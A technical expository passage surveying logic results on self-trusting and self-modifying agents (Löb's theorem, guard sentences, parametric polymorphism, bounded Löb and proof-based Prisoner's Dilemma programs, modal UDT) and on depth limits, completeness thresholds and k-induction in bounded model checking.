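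Fallenstein's proof that the theories are consistent is based on this case. ZFC proves that every finite tower of this kind is consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by a finite calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows one by one. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so T₀ would itself be inconsistent.

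The tower would also be extremely tall. If the coding uses at least one decimal digit for each symbol, a contradiction with 1,000 symbols has a number of at least 10⁹⁹⁹. An agent that had rewritten itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have used about 4 × 10²⁶ theories. Only a contradiction of 27 symbols or fewer could have stopped the agent by now, and mathematicians would surely have noticed one that short.

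### Which guards work

In the comments on the blog post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the post's author favors a different method, partly because it does not depend on "an arbitrary choice of unprovable formula". However, many formulas fail as guards, so the choice is less arbitrary than this suggests.

If PA can prove that the guard holds for every n, as with "n = n", the guard does nothing and the theories are inconsistent. If the guard is false for some number, the chain stops there. A guard can also fail when it is true for every number but PA cannot prove that it is. An example is c(n), the sentence "n does not encode a PA proof of ⊥". Let X be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves X.

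- If c(n) is true for every n, then each Tₙ proves its guard and therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each Tₙ also contains PA, so it proves X, and hence that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. So every Tₙ is inconsistent.
- If c(n) is false for some n, then PA is inconsistent, and so is every theory that contains PA.

Either way, X is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if X has a PA proof, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, and the theories really are inconsistent. The guard "n does not encode a PA proof that PA is consistent" fails for the same reason, since PA could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent.

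With the ZFC guard, the second half of the argument fails, because a contradiction in ZFC need not be a contradiction in PA. If ZFC were inconsistent, the sequence would shrink to a finite tower with PA at the bottom. This suggests that a guard should refer to a theory that could be inconsistent even if PA is consistent, and that is strong enough to prove the finite towers consistent.

ZF and ZFC both qualify. Gödel proved that if ZF is consistent then so is ZFC, so either both guards hold for every n or both eventually fail. Fallenstein also gives a guard that doesn't mention set theory, "n does not encode a contradiction in T₀", where T₀ is the first theory in the sequence. The designer then only has to assume that PA is consistent, that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and so on through the finite levels. This is a much weaker assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

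The device is also older than the research on self-modifying AI. In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) reproduce a construction that Albert Visser published in 1988. Each theory in it trusts the next as long as no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF. Visser's theories are consistent but prove some false sentences. When Łełyk and Walsh adapt the construction to get sounder theories, they replace ZF with a theory chosen to show how much the proof needs to assume. A designer could likewise use the weakest guard that works, which would be a reason for the choice. But using ZF instead would not weaken the sound version's guarantee, as long as ZF is consistent. Premise 2 of the objection, that a nearby value would reverse the verdict, is false for the guards that work.

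### A number that nobody sets

Fallenstein also devised a method called parametric polymorphism, in which the theory contains a number κ whose value nobody ever supplies. The theory, T_κ, is PA with the extra symbol κ and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

No axiom determines how large κ is, and its nickname is "the number of ineffable mystery".

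We can show by induction that the axioms of T_κ are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n, which is exactly what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1.

An agent using T_κ can approve a successor that uses the same theory, provided its goal is "the world stays safe for κ steps". If the successor has a proof that the world will stay safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that the world will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover, and its own step brings the total back to κ. Since the theorem is true whatever κ is, the world stays safe for any number of steps, even though the agent itself can prove safety only for κ steps.

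A commenter on the post about transfinite parametric polymorphism explains that an agent of this kind cannot rule out that its successors become inconsistent after step κ. The agent approves them anyway because its goal covers nothing after that step. A goal such as getting the button pressed eventually doesn't fit this form.

The post tried to improve on this by giving the agent an outside component that always answers yes when the agent asks whether κ is larger than some number. The agent then needs no guard sentence, and its goal no longer has to mention κ. The post acknowledges that such an agent is open to the procrastination paradox unless any failure of its goal always shows up after finitely many steps. The post also attempted to replace κ with an infinite ordinal, but its author later found an error in the proof.

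### What no guard can do

The unprovable element cannot be removed altogether. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. It shows that a computable sequence of sound theories can have each theory prove the next consistent, but that PA cannot prove this in a single general statement for any computable sequence of consistent theories. PA can at best verify the links one at a time. So every endless chain must contain something that acts as a guard, though the theorem leaves open what it is. Łełyk and Walsh add that the known chains generally rely on "self-reference or other *ad hoc* tricks", and they doubt that natural theories alone could form one.

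Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong found a second limit, which concerns full soundness. If each theory in a computable sequence contains PA and proves that everything the next one proves is true, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. Choosing another guard in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version would therefore change what the false belief is about, but some false belief would remain.

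Łełyk and Walsh describe a sharper version, due to Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, and 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where the remaining condition can be checked by a bounded calculation. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there are computable chains in which each theory is 1-consistent and proves that the next one is 1-consistent, but that no such chain exists for 2-consistency.

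The proof again applies Gödel's theorem to a sentence about the chain. Let D be the sentence "there is a computable chain of 2-consistent theories, each proving that the next is 2-consistent". If D is true, the first theory in the chain proves that the second is 2-consistent. The first theory is also consistent with the true statement that the remaining theories form a chain. The first theory is therefore consistent with D, because the chain starting at the second theory is an example of what D describes. So D implies that D is consistent with the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms together with D would then prove their own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem they are inconsistent, and D is false.

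1-consistency is enough to make a theory's proofs of "eventually" sentences reliable, so a more ambitious chain than Fallenstein and Christiano's might be possible. Its designer would still have to show that agents using it do not procrastinate. Łełyk and Walsh also show that chains for 2-consistency can exist if the sequence is allowed to be too complicated for any program to list, and that whether they exist then depends on how one encodes the sequence. An agent that has to write its successor's code can't use such a chain.

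### Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs

All of this applies to agents that insist on proof, and Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility and need no guard sentence. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means, roughly, that they do what they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. The paper aims to show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

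This is easy if the agent chooses its whole policy, its response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Any plan that includes a self-modification has a counterpart in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then behaves the same way. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made.

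Their more interesting theorem is about an agent that makes one decision at a time. It relies on five assumptions:

- Modifying oneself to take some later action is exactly as good as pretending to and then taking that action anyway.
- Each modification changes the response to only one observation, and cannot force a further modification.
- The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule.
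- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best joint plan.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its own rule as by fixing the best action now.

Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It takes the place of step 3, in which the old agent trusted the new agent's proofs. The unsigned research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examine what happens if the assumption is only approximately true. If the agent's estimate falls short by up to ε, the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. The preference disappears completely only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together.

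The fourth assumption can fail in a simple game. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It wins $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to picking red on the other occasion, green has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) dollars and red has one of 5q, so it picks red whenever q is above two thirds. An agent that does this would gain by rewriting itself to pick green both times. Whether it trusts itself depends on q, which comes from its prior.

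Probabilistic systems do not entirely avoid the older problems either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier one, by Christiano and others, suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based agents do. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about that work, says that it does not resolve the Löbian obstacle.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* also proves a counterpart to the theorem on nonstandard models. It considers systems that assign probabilities to sentences and are certain of every true statement that one of those probabilities lies strictly between two given numbers. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If the probability of G were less than 1, the system would be certain of that fact, which is G itself, so the probability would be 1. This is a contradiction, so the probability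 is exactly 1. The system is then certain that G's probability is less than 1, and also certain that it is more than 0.9, more than 0.99 and so on without end. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, and the post proves that such a system must give probability zero to the ordinary numbers being the right model of arithmetic.

Demski and colleagues also point out that their theorem requires an agent to reason about its own expectations, which no computable system can do perfectly. They hope to build a more realistic version on logical induction, a method by which a program with limited computing time gradually improves the probabilities it assigns to mathematical statements. Early in that process the probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent bases its commitments on its earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues say the agent's initial judgements would be "basically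 arbitrary", and they have not yet found conditions that stop a bad starting point from affecting later decisions.

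## Limits on how long an agent searches for a proof

An agent that acts on proofs needs a rule for when to stop looking, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would otherwise go on forever. The usual rule is a proof budget k, which means the agent checks every possible proof of up to k symbols and then stops. The choice between nearby values of k is arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to prefer a budget of a billion symbols to a billion and one. Much of what we know about the effects of k comes from programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

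In this game two players meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each player 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 0.

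Programs that can read each other's source code can do better. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. Two copies get 2 points each, and neither owner can gain by entering a different program, because the remaining copy would then defect. But as Levine points out, CliqueBot also defects against a program that works exactly the same way but is formatted differently.

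FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, however the opponent's code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that limits the proof's length, called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

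### Safe at every budget, cooperative at large ones

If the theory DupocBot uses for its proofs is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. The argument doesn't depend on the search limit k, so the guarantee holds for every k.

A program that always defects has the same guarantee, so DupocBot is only interesting if it also cooperates sometimes, and whether it does depends on k. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name both programs, so with a budget of 10 symbols DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot once the budget is large enough, because a single fixed-length proof shows that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k) for every k, and applying it to a particular k adds only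 about as many symbols as it takes to write k down.

Less obviously, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and the other's cooperation depends in turn on finding a proof about the first. Both searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stopped agents from approving copies of themselves.

Take two FairBots with no limit on proof length, and let φ be the sentence "both cooperate". PA can verify from their code that if φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. So PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA then proves φ, and both FairBots cooperate.

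With a budget, the existence of a proof is not enough, because it may be longer than k. Critch (2016) dealt with this by proving a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. Under suitable conditions on the theory, the bounded theorem is:

If the theory proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then there is a bound k₀ such that φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₀.

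For the two DupocBots, φ(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If that sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the premise holds. They therefore cooperate for every k above k₀, which is an eventual guarantee.

The proof uses a second, much smaller budget m, which grows roughly like a power of the number of digits in k. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences supplies a sentence ψ(k) that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then φ(k)". The argument then runs as follows, for large k:

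1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols. The theory can check that proof and so prove that it exists. Combining this with ψ(k) gives a proof of φ(k), and because m is so small, the whole proof fits within k symbols.
2. By the premise of the theorem, φ(k) is then true.
3. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, φ(k) is true. But that is what ψ(k) says, so the theory has proved ψ(k). One fixed proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k adds about as many symbols as k has digits, so the result fits within m.
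4. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct, and φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

### How large the budget must be

Nobody has calculated k₀. Each "for large k" in the argument leaves a constant unspecified, and the amount of work needed to check a proof inside the theory matters a great deal. Critch assumed in the original argument that this work is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for their own system, which is still enough because m is so much smaller than k.

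Such a bound can make k₀ look enormous. Suppose, for example, that checking a proof of m symbols took exactly m¹⁶ symbols, and that m were (log₂ k)². The length of the check would then stay below k only once k passed 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The true threshold could be far lower, since this calculation only shows where one particular argument begins to work.

Designers can't avoid the problem by choosing a huge k. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, a naive search would have to go through about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what their programs do instead of running them.

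In September 2026 Levine posed the missing calculation as an open problem. Given a proof of "□φ → φ" with k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of φ need? A polynomial answer with explicit constants, for one standard theory, would turn Löbian cooperation "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak theory, and recording the smallest k at which the programs cooperate. One could then check whether this k grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

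*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) appeared in a logic journal, but its proof had a gap. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in July 2026 while auditing Levine's open problem and proposed a fix, and Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine says the theorem requires an "internal domination", which probably means that the theory itself must be able to prove that k outgrows the resources needed in step 1. Its merely being true would not be enough, because step 3 requires carrying out the first two steps within the theory.

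*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an earlier workshop paper by Duclaux's group, formalised proof-based games in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. According to Levine, this work includes a version of Critch's theorem for a purpose-built proof calculus. The group's later paper proves the theorem for a system based on PA, also in Lean. k₀ is therefore known to exist for that system, but its size is unknown.

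If the designer sets k too low, two DupocBots get 0 points each instead of 2, but neither loses a point. The budget can also be too low for some opponents and not others. A proof of at most k symbols can name only finitely many programs, so DupocBot(k) defects against all but finitely many programs. It therefore defects against infinitely many copies of CooperateBot padded with useless code. Each of them would get cooperation from a DupocBot with a large enough budget, but no single budget is large enough for all of them.

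### When a larger budget makes things worse

Critch and colleagues also consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots cooperate if their search budget is tiny, because neither can find a relevant proof, but they defect if it is large. The Löbian argument also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so a proof that both defect exists, and with a large budget each CupodBot finds it.

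A program called DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so any proof that DIMCID defects yields a proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By bounded Löb, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues refuted this.

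Raising an agent's search limit is safe only if someone has shown how the extra proofs will affect what it does. DupocBot defects by default, so extra proofs can only add cases in which it safely cooperates. But they can make CupodBot and DIMCID defect, because those programs cooperate by default.

### Proving that a search has failed

When a search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, a theory such as PA can prove that it failed by checking that every candidate proof fails. But that proof may be much longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that some failed searches have no short proof of failure. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

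If the theory had a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making the proved statement false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols, which means the theory cannot always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed search.

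This limit makes the outcome of some games unknown. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, the search fails for any limit of k symbols, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's k-symbol search fails.

If a proof that short exists, it would settle an open question in logic. A consistent theory can prove, for each n, that none of its own proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the number of symbols needed to prove this is at least n raised to some fixed positive power, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. They would be enough if DupocBot found the proof it needs. Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that DupocBot doesn't find it, label the results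 that depend on this, and repeat their analysis on the opposite assumption.

The relative size of the two programs' budgets matters here. When both have the same budget, raising it lets DupocBot search for longer proofs but also gives it a longer search by CupodTrollBot to reason about. Raising DupocBot's budget alone would help, because for any fixed search by CupodTrollBot, there is a proof of some length that the search fails.

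PrudentBot runs into the same difficulty. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition lets it take advantage of CooperateBot. Whether two PrudentBots with the same large budget cooperate depends on the open question about consistency proofs. The version without a budget avoids the difficulty by using a stronger theory for the second proof, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

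### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k). Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. Their proof depends on how they encode the two actions.

Statements of arithmetic are only about numbers, so a program's actions need numerical codes. The obvious encoding makes "cooperate" 0 and "defect" 1, though the reverse would work equally well. The choice is a convention, but it could affect short proofs. PA's axioms treat 0 and 1 differently, so the shortest proof that a program cooperates might be a few symbols longer than the corresponding proof that its mirror image defects. If the search limit k fell between the two lengths, one search would succeed and the other would fail.

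Duclaux and colleagues fix a proof system S in which this cannot happen. It consists of PA, two extra symbols c_C and c_D for the codes of the two actions, and the axiom

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

The axiom doesn't specify which code belongs to which action. S contains the axiom in both orders, so swapping c_C and c_D throughout a proof turns axioms into axioms without adding steps. Every symbol counts as one towards the length of a proof, so the swapped proof is exactly as long as the original. If a program's name were an ordinary numeral, it would stay the same when the actions are swapped. Each name therefore combines c_C and c_D with a number that the program shares with its mirror image.

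DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the two actions everywhere, including inside the programs, turns each program into the other. The statement DupocBot is trying to prove then becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot is trying to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had a proof that it cooperates, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default.

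Without the symmetry, this argument would leave two more possibilities. If only DupocBot's search succeeded, both would cooperate, and if only CupodBot's succeeded, both would defect. The result might still hold in a system that sets "cooperate" to 0, but it would need a different proof. S removes the dependence on the encoding by design, much as the cart's controller removed the dependence on N by planning to come to rest.

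### Agents that prove what each action leads to

Even an agent that can search through proofs of any length has to use some particular theory. Modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, describes such an idealised agent. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, and it can find out whether any given sentence has a proof. ("Modal" refers to the logic of provability.) The designer ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and lists the actions. The agent then does the following:

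1. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through the actions in order, looking for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which it finds one.
2. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome.
3. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action, the first on the list.

The order of the outcomes matters. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its program first searches for a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5. Let φ be "the agent takes the $5". A proof of φ would also show that the agent doesn't take the $10, which would make "if I take the $10, I get nothing" vacuously true, so the program would find its proof and take the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ. The agent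 therefore takes the $5.

Modal UDT avoids this by first searching for a proof that some action yields $10. "If I take the $10, I get $10" is easy to prove. "If I take the $5, I get $10" is true only if the agent doesn't take the $5, but the agent would take the $5 if it found a proof of that statement. A sound theory therefore can't prove it, so the agent takes the $10.

Another remedy is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. A sound theory can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore never has to act on the rule. But the rule prevents the theory from ruling out any action in advance, which removes the misleading proof about the $10.

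The order of the actions matters less. If two actions provably lead to the same outcome, the agent takes whichever the designer listed first. The default action can matter more. Suppose action 1 wins a prize if PA is consistent and action 2 wins it if PA is inconsistent. An agent using PA can't prove that either action wins, so whether it gets the prize depends on which action the designer listed first.

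### How strong the theory must be

A stronger theory solves that problem. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. These theories make up the finite tower that remains when a guard sentence fails. An agent using PA+1 can prove that action 1 wins the prize, so the default action no longer matters.

A decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it reaches its decision. A general theorem covers every problem that is provably fair and stated in terms of what PA can prove. For each of these problems, there is a number n₀ such that modal UDT using PA+n gets the best outcome any agent could get whenever n ≥ n₀. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits this form of the theorem to Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, and adds that it should also hold for agents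 with the chicken rule.

A fair problem amounts to a table with one outcome for each action. If the agent's theory proves every row of the table, the agent finds a proof for the best outcome in it. If the theory is also sound, the agent can't stop earlier at an outcome better than any in the table, because the theory would have to prove something false. The rows may include statements such as "PA does not prove that PA is consistent". PA+n settles every such statement once n is at least the number of levels of provability nested in the statement. The designer can therefore work out a sufficient n from the problem, but nobody can yet do this for DupocBot's budget.

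But no single n is enough for all fair problems. For any fixed n, one can construct a problem with two actions that rewards an agent only if it does the opposite of what modal UDT with that n does on the same problem. This is called that version's "evil" problem. It is fair because every agent that takes the same action gets the same result. Modal UDT with that n always loses, while a trivial program that always takes the other action wins. A version with a large enough n also wins, but it has its own evil problem.

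For any finite list of problems, the designer can use the largest n that any of them requires. Adding all the consistency axioms at once would cover every fair problem about provability in PA, but the resulting agent would have an evil problem about provability in its own larger theory. No n is therefore optimal for an agent that might face any fair problem, although each problem has a high enough n.

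The theorem also does not cover problems that reward an agent for what others can prove about it. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that starts with PA and moves to the next theory after each failed search, so that its later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. PA+100 cannot always predict what this agent does, even if the agent makes fewer than 100 searches.

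Suppose action 2 pays 5 points. Action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 pays 10. If it found one, it would take action 1, and the payment of 10 would mean that PA+100 had proved something false. So it finds no such proof and takes action 2. But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes action 2, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes action 2. A finite calculation would then confirm that action 1 pays 10, and the agent would take action 1 at its first search.

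In a second problem, action 2 again yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10. To do the same, modal UDT would have to prove that PA+100 is consistent. The theories it uses in its few searches are far too weak to prove this, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

An agent that started with PA+101 could supply the missing proof and get the 10. But if the game's designer knows which theory the agent starts with, the designer can use PA+101 to make the prediction instead, and the agent gets 5 again.

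## Depth limits and symbolic parameters in software verification

An agent with a proof budget searches for a proof and gives up at a limit. Software engineers often search instead for a run in which the program fails. Bounded model checking does this by examining every possible run of a program, but only up to a fixed number of steps. This number is the search depth, and engineers often have to guess it.

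*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced bounded model checking. The checker writes the program's first k steps as a logical formula, and each solution to the formula describes, step by step, a run that reaches a bad state within those steps. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If no solution exists, no run fails within k steps.

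### A counter that fails at step 12

Suppose a program has a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. The counter has four bits, so it can hold the numbers 0 to 15, and after 15 it returns to 0. The program breaks if the counter ever reaches 12. If xᵢ is the counter's value after i steps, the formula for depth 10 is

x₀ = 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 1 and ... and x₁₀ = x₉ + 1, and (x₀ = 12 or x₁ = 12 or ... or x₁₀ = 12).

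The part before the bracket forces the values to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. None of them is 12, so the formula has no solution and the checker reports no bug. At depth 12 the formula includes two more steps and has a solution, so the checker prints the run from 0 to 12. An engineer could also find this bug by running the program, but most programs take inputs, and the formula covers all possible inputs at once.

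Now suppose the engineer repairs the program so that the counter returns to 0 after 9. The repaired program passes at both depths, so at depth 10 the checker gives the same report for a correct program and for one that fails two steps later. The report is true of both because it only rules out failures in the first 10 steps.

### Depths beyond which nothing new can happen

The repaired counter repeatedly counts from 0 to 9. After 9 steps it has reached every state it ever will, so a check to depth 9 proves that it never fails. *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2004) calls such a depth a completeness threshold, which means that if no run fails within it, no run ever fails. Depths of 9, 10 and 1,000 all give the same guarantee here, so picking one of them arbitrarily does no harm.

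Looking for the smallest threshold doesn't help, because knowing it would mean already knowing whether the program is correct. It is 0 for a correct program, which has no failure to find, and the length of the shortest failing run for a faulty one. Clarke and colleagues instead look for a larger threshold that depends only on how the program moves between states. To prove that something bad never happens, it is enough to search deep enough to reach every reachable state by its shortest route. This depth is 9 for the repaired counter and 15 for the faulty one.

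Standard algorithms can find this depth from a list of all the states, but a system with 100 on-off variables has about 10³⁰ states. A solver can more easily check the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, and Biere and colleagues showed that this length also works as a threshold. However, it may be much larger than necessary. For example, if a system can jump from any state to any other, one step is enough to reach every state, but a run can still visit all of them before repeating one. Sometimes even the smallest threshold that works is too large to check. A 64-bit counter that goes up by 1 takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps to reach its last value.

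Biere and colleagues encountered both situations in their tests. For a circuit that rotates the contents of up to ten registers, they proved that a depth equal to the number of registers is enough. They had no threshold for a circuit that shares a resource among several users, so when they wanted to show that every request eventually gets an answer, they could only rule out counterexamples of the lengths they tried, 5 and 10.

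Programs that accept data of any size have infinitely many states, so these thresholds are usually infinite. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, look for thresholds in the size of the data instead. One of their examples sorts an array (a numbered row of memory cells) by comparing neighbouring cells. They show that checking arrays of size 2 is enough to prove that the program never reads outside an array of any size. The sorting loop stops at the same distance from the end of every array, so if it overran an array of 1,000 cells, it would also overrun an array of two.

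Testing a larger size can miss a bug that a smaller size would reveal. Suppose the program also reads the sixth cell and runs only on arrays with at least two cells. It then fails for sizes 2 to 5 and works for every larger size, so checking only size 10 would miss the bug. Reinhard and colleagues warn that engineers often justify small bounds with the unproven intuition that bugs tend to show up on small inputs.

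### Limits that a checker can test

CBMC, a checker for C, and Kani, a related checker for Rust, limit how many times each loop can run. They replace the loop with k copies of its body, followed by an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop has finished. If some input needs another iteration, the assertion fails and the engineer learns that k is too small.

*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) states that if every unwinding assertion passes, the result covers all runs of the program, and otherwise it covers only the runs within the limit. Its examples include ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, whose loops process exactly 256 numbers. For such a loop, limits of 300 and 400 give the same guarantee, and a limit of 200 produces an error message. The engineer doesn't have to know the required limit beforehand, because the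 checker shows whether the chosen one is high enough.

Sometimes engineers know the threshold, but checking up to it takes too long. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop never runs more than 93 times, so they set the limit to 94, but the check had not finished after an hour.

### Proving safety by induction

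k-induction can prove that a program is safe forever without searching to a completeness threshold. It needs two checks. The base case is an ordinary bounded check that the first k states are safe. The inductive step is a check that any k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, can only lead to another safe state. If both succeed, the first k states are safe, so the next one is, and so on without end.

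For the repaired counter, the inductive step fails at k = 1 because 11 is a safe value and the next value is 12. The counter never reaches 11, but the inductive step covers every state, including unreachable ones. It fails at k = 2 because of the run 10, 11, 12. It succeeds at k = 3 because no value leads to 10 now that 9 leads back to 0. The base case also succeeds, so checking three steps at a time proves that the counter never reaches 12, as would any larger k.

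For some programs no k works. If the counter can also pause, it could stay at 11 for any number of steps and then move to 12, so the inductive step fails however large k is. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with industrial controllers that contain internal counters. In such cases the checker returns "unknown" instead of "safe", so a bad choice of k leaves the engineer without a proof but does not produce a false one.

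The remedy is to prove a stronger statement, which engineers call an invariant. The repaired counter never goes above 9, and this is easy to prove even if the counter can pause, because any value up to 9 leads to another value up to 9. Someone has to think of the invariant. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the checker of that name, a language model can suggest invariants, which the checker uses only after verifying them.

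Delmas and colleagues also used an invariant for the common-divisor program. Kani then had to execute the loop body only twice, however many times the real loop runs, and the check took 0.54 seconds. But they proved only that the answer is positive, not that it divides both numbers, because the solver could not complete the last step of the stronger proof.

### How engineers use these limits

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani. Engineers had set a loop limit themselves in 54% of the checks. Among these, the median largest limit per check was only two, although one check had a limit of 1,515. Loop invariants appeared in only three projects.

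All 24 projects use unwinding assertions. If these pass, even a loop limit of two is enough for every input that the check allows. When Kolyakov and colleagues ran the checks, only two failed because a loop limit was too small.

Engineers also decide which inputs to allow, and 63% of the checks restrict them. Kolyakov and colleagues could not tell whether the engineers chose small limits because they were sufficient or because they reduced computation. They found mistakes in the property or the input restriction of 35 checks, 34 of which passed anyway. One of these was supposed to cover the inputs that should not crash the program. It excluded other inputs with a condition of the form "the address is not A, or it is not B", which is true of every address, so it excluded every input and passed without covering any.

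A loop limit that is too low usually produces a warning, so an arbitrary-looking limit of 2 may be harmless. The condition written next to it may still be a problem, because a restriction that is too strict usually makes the check easier to pass.

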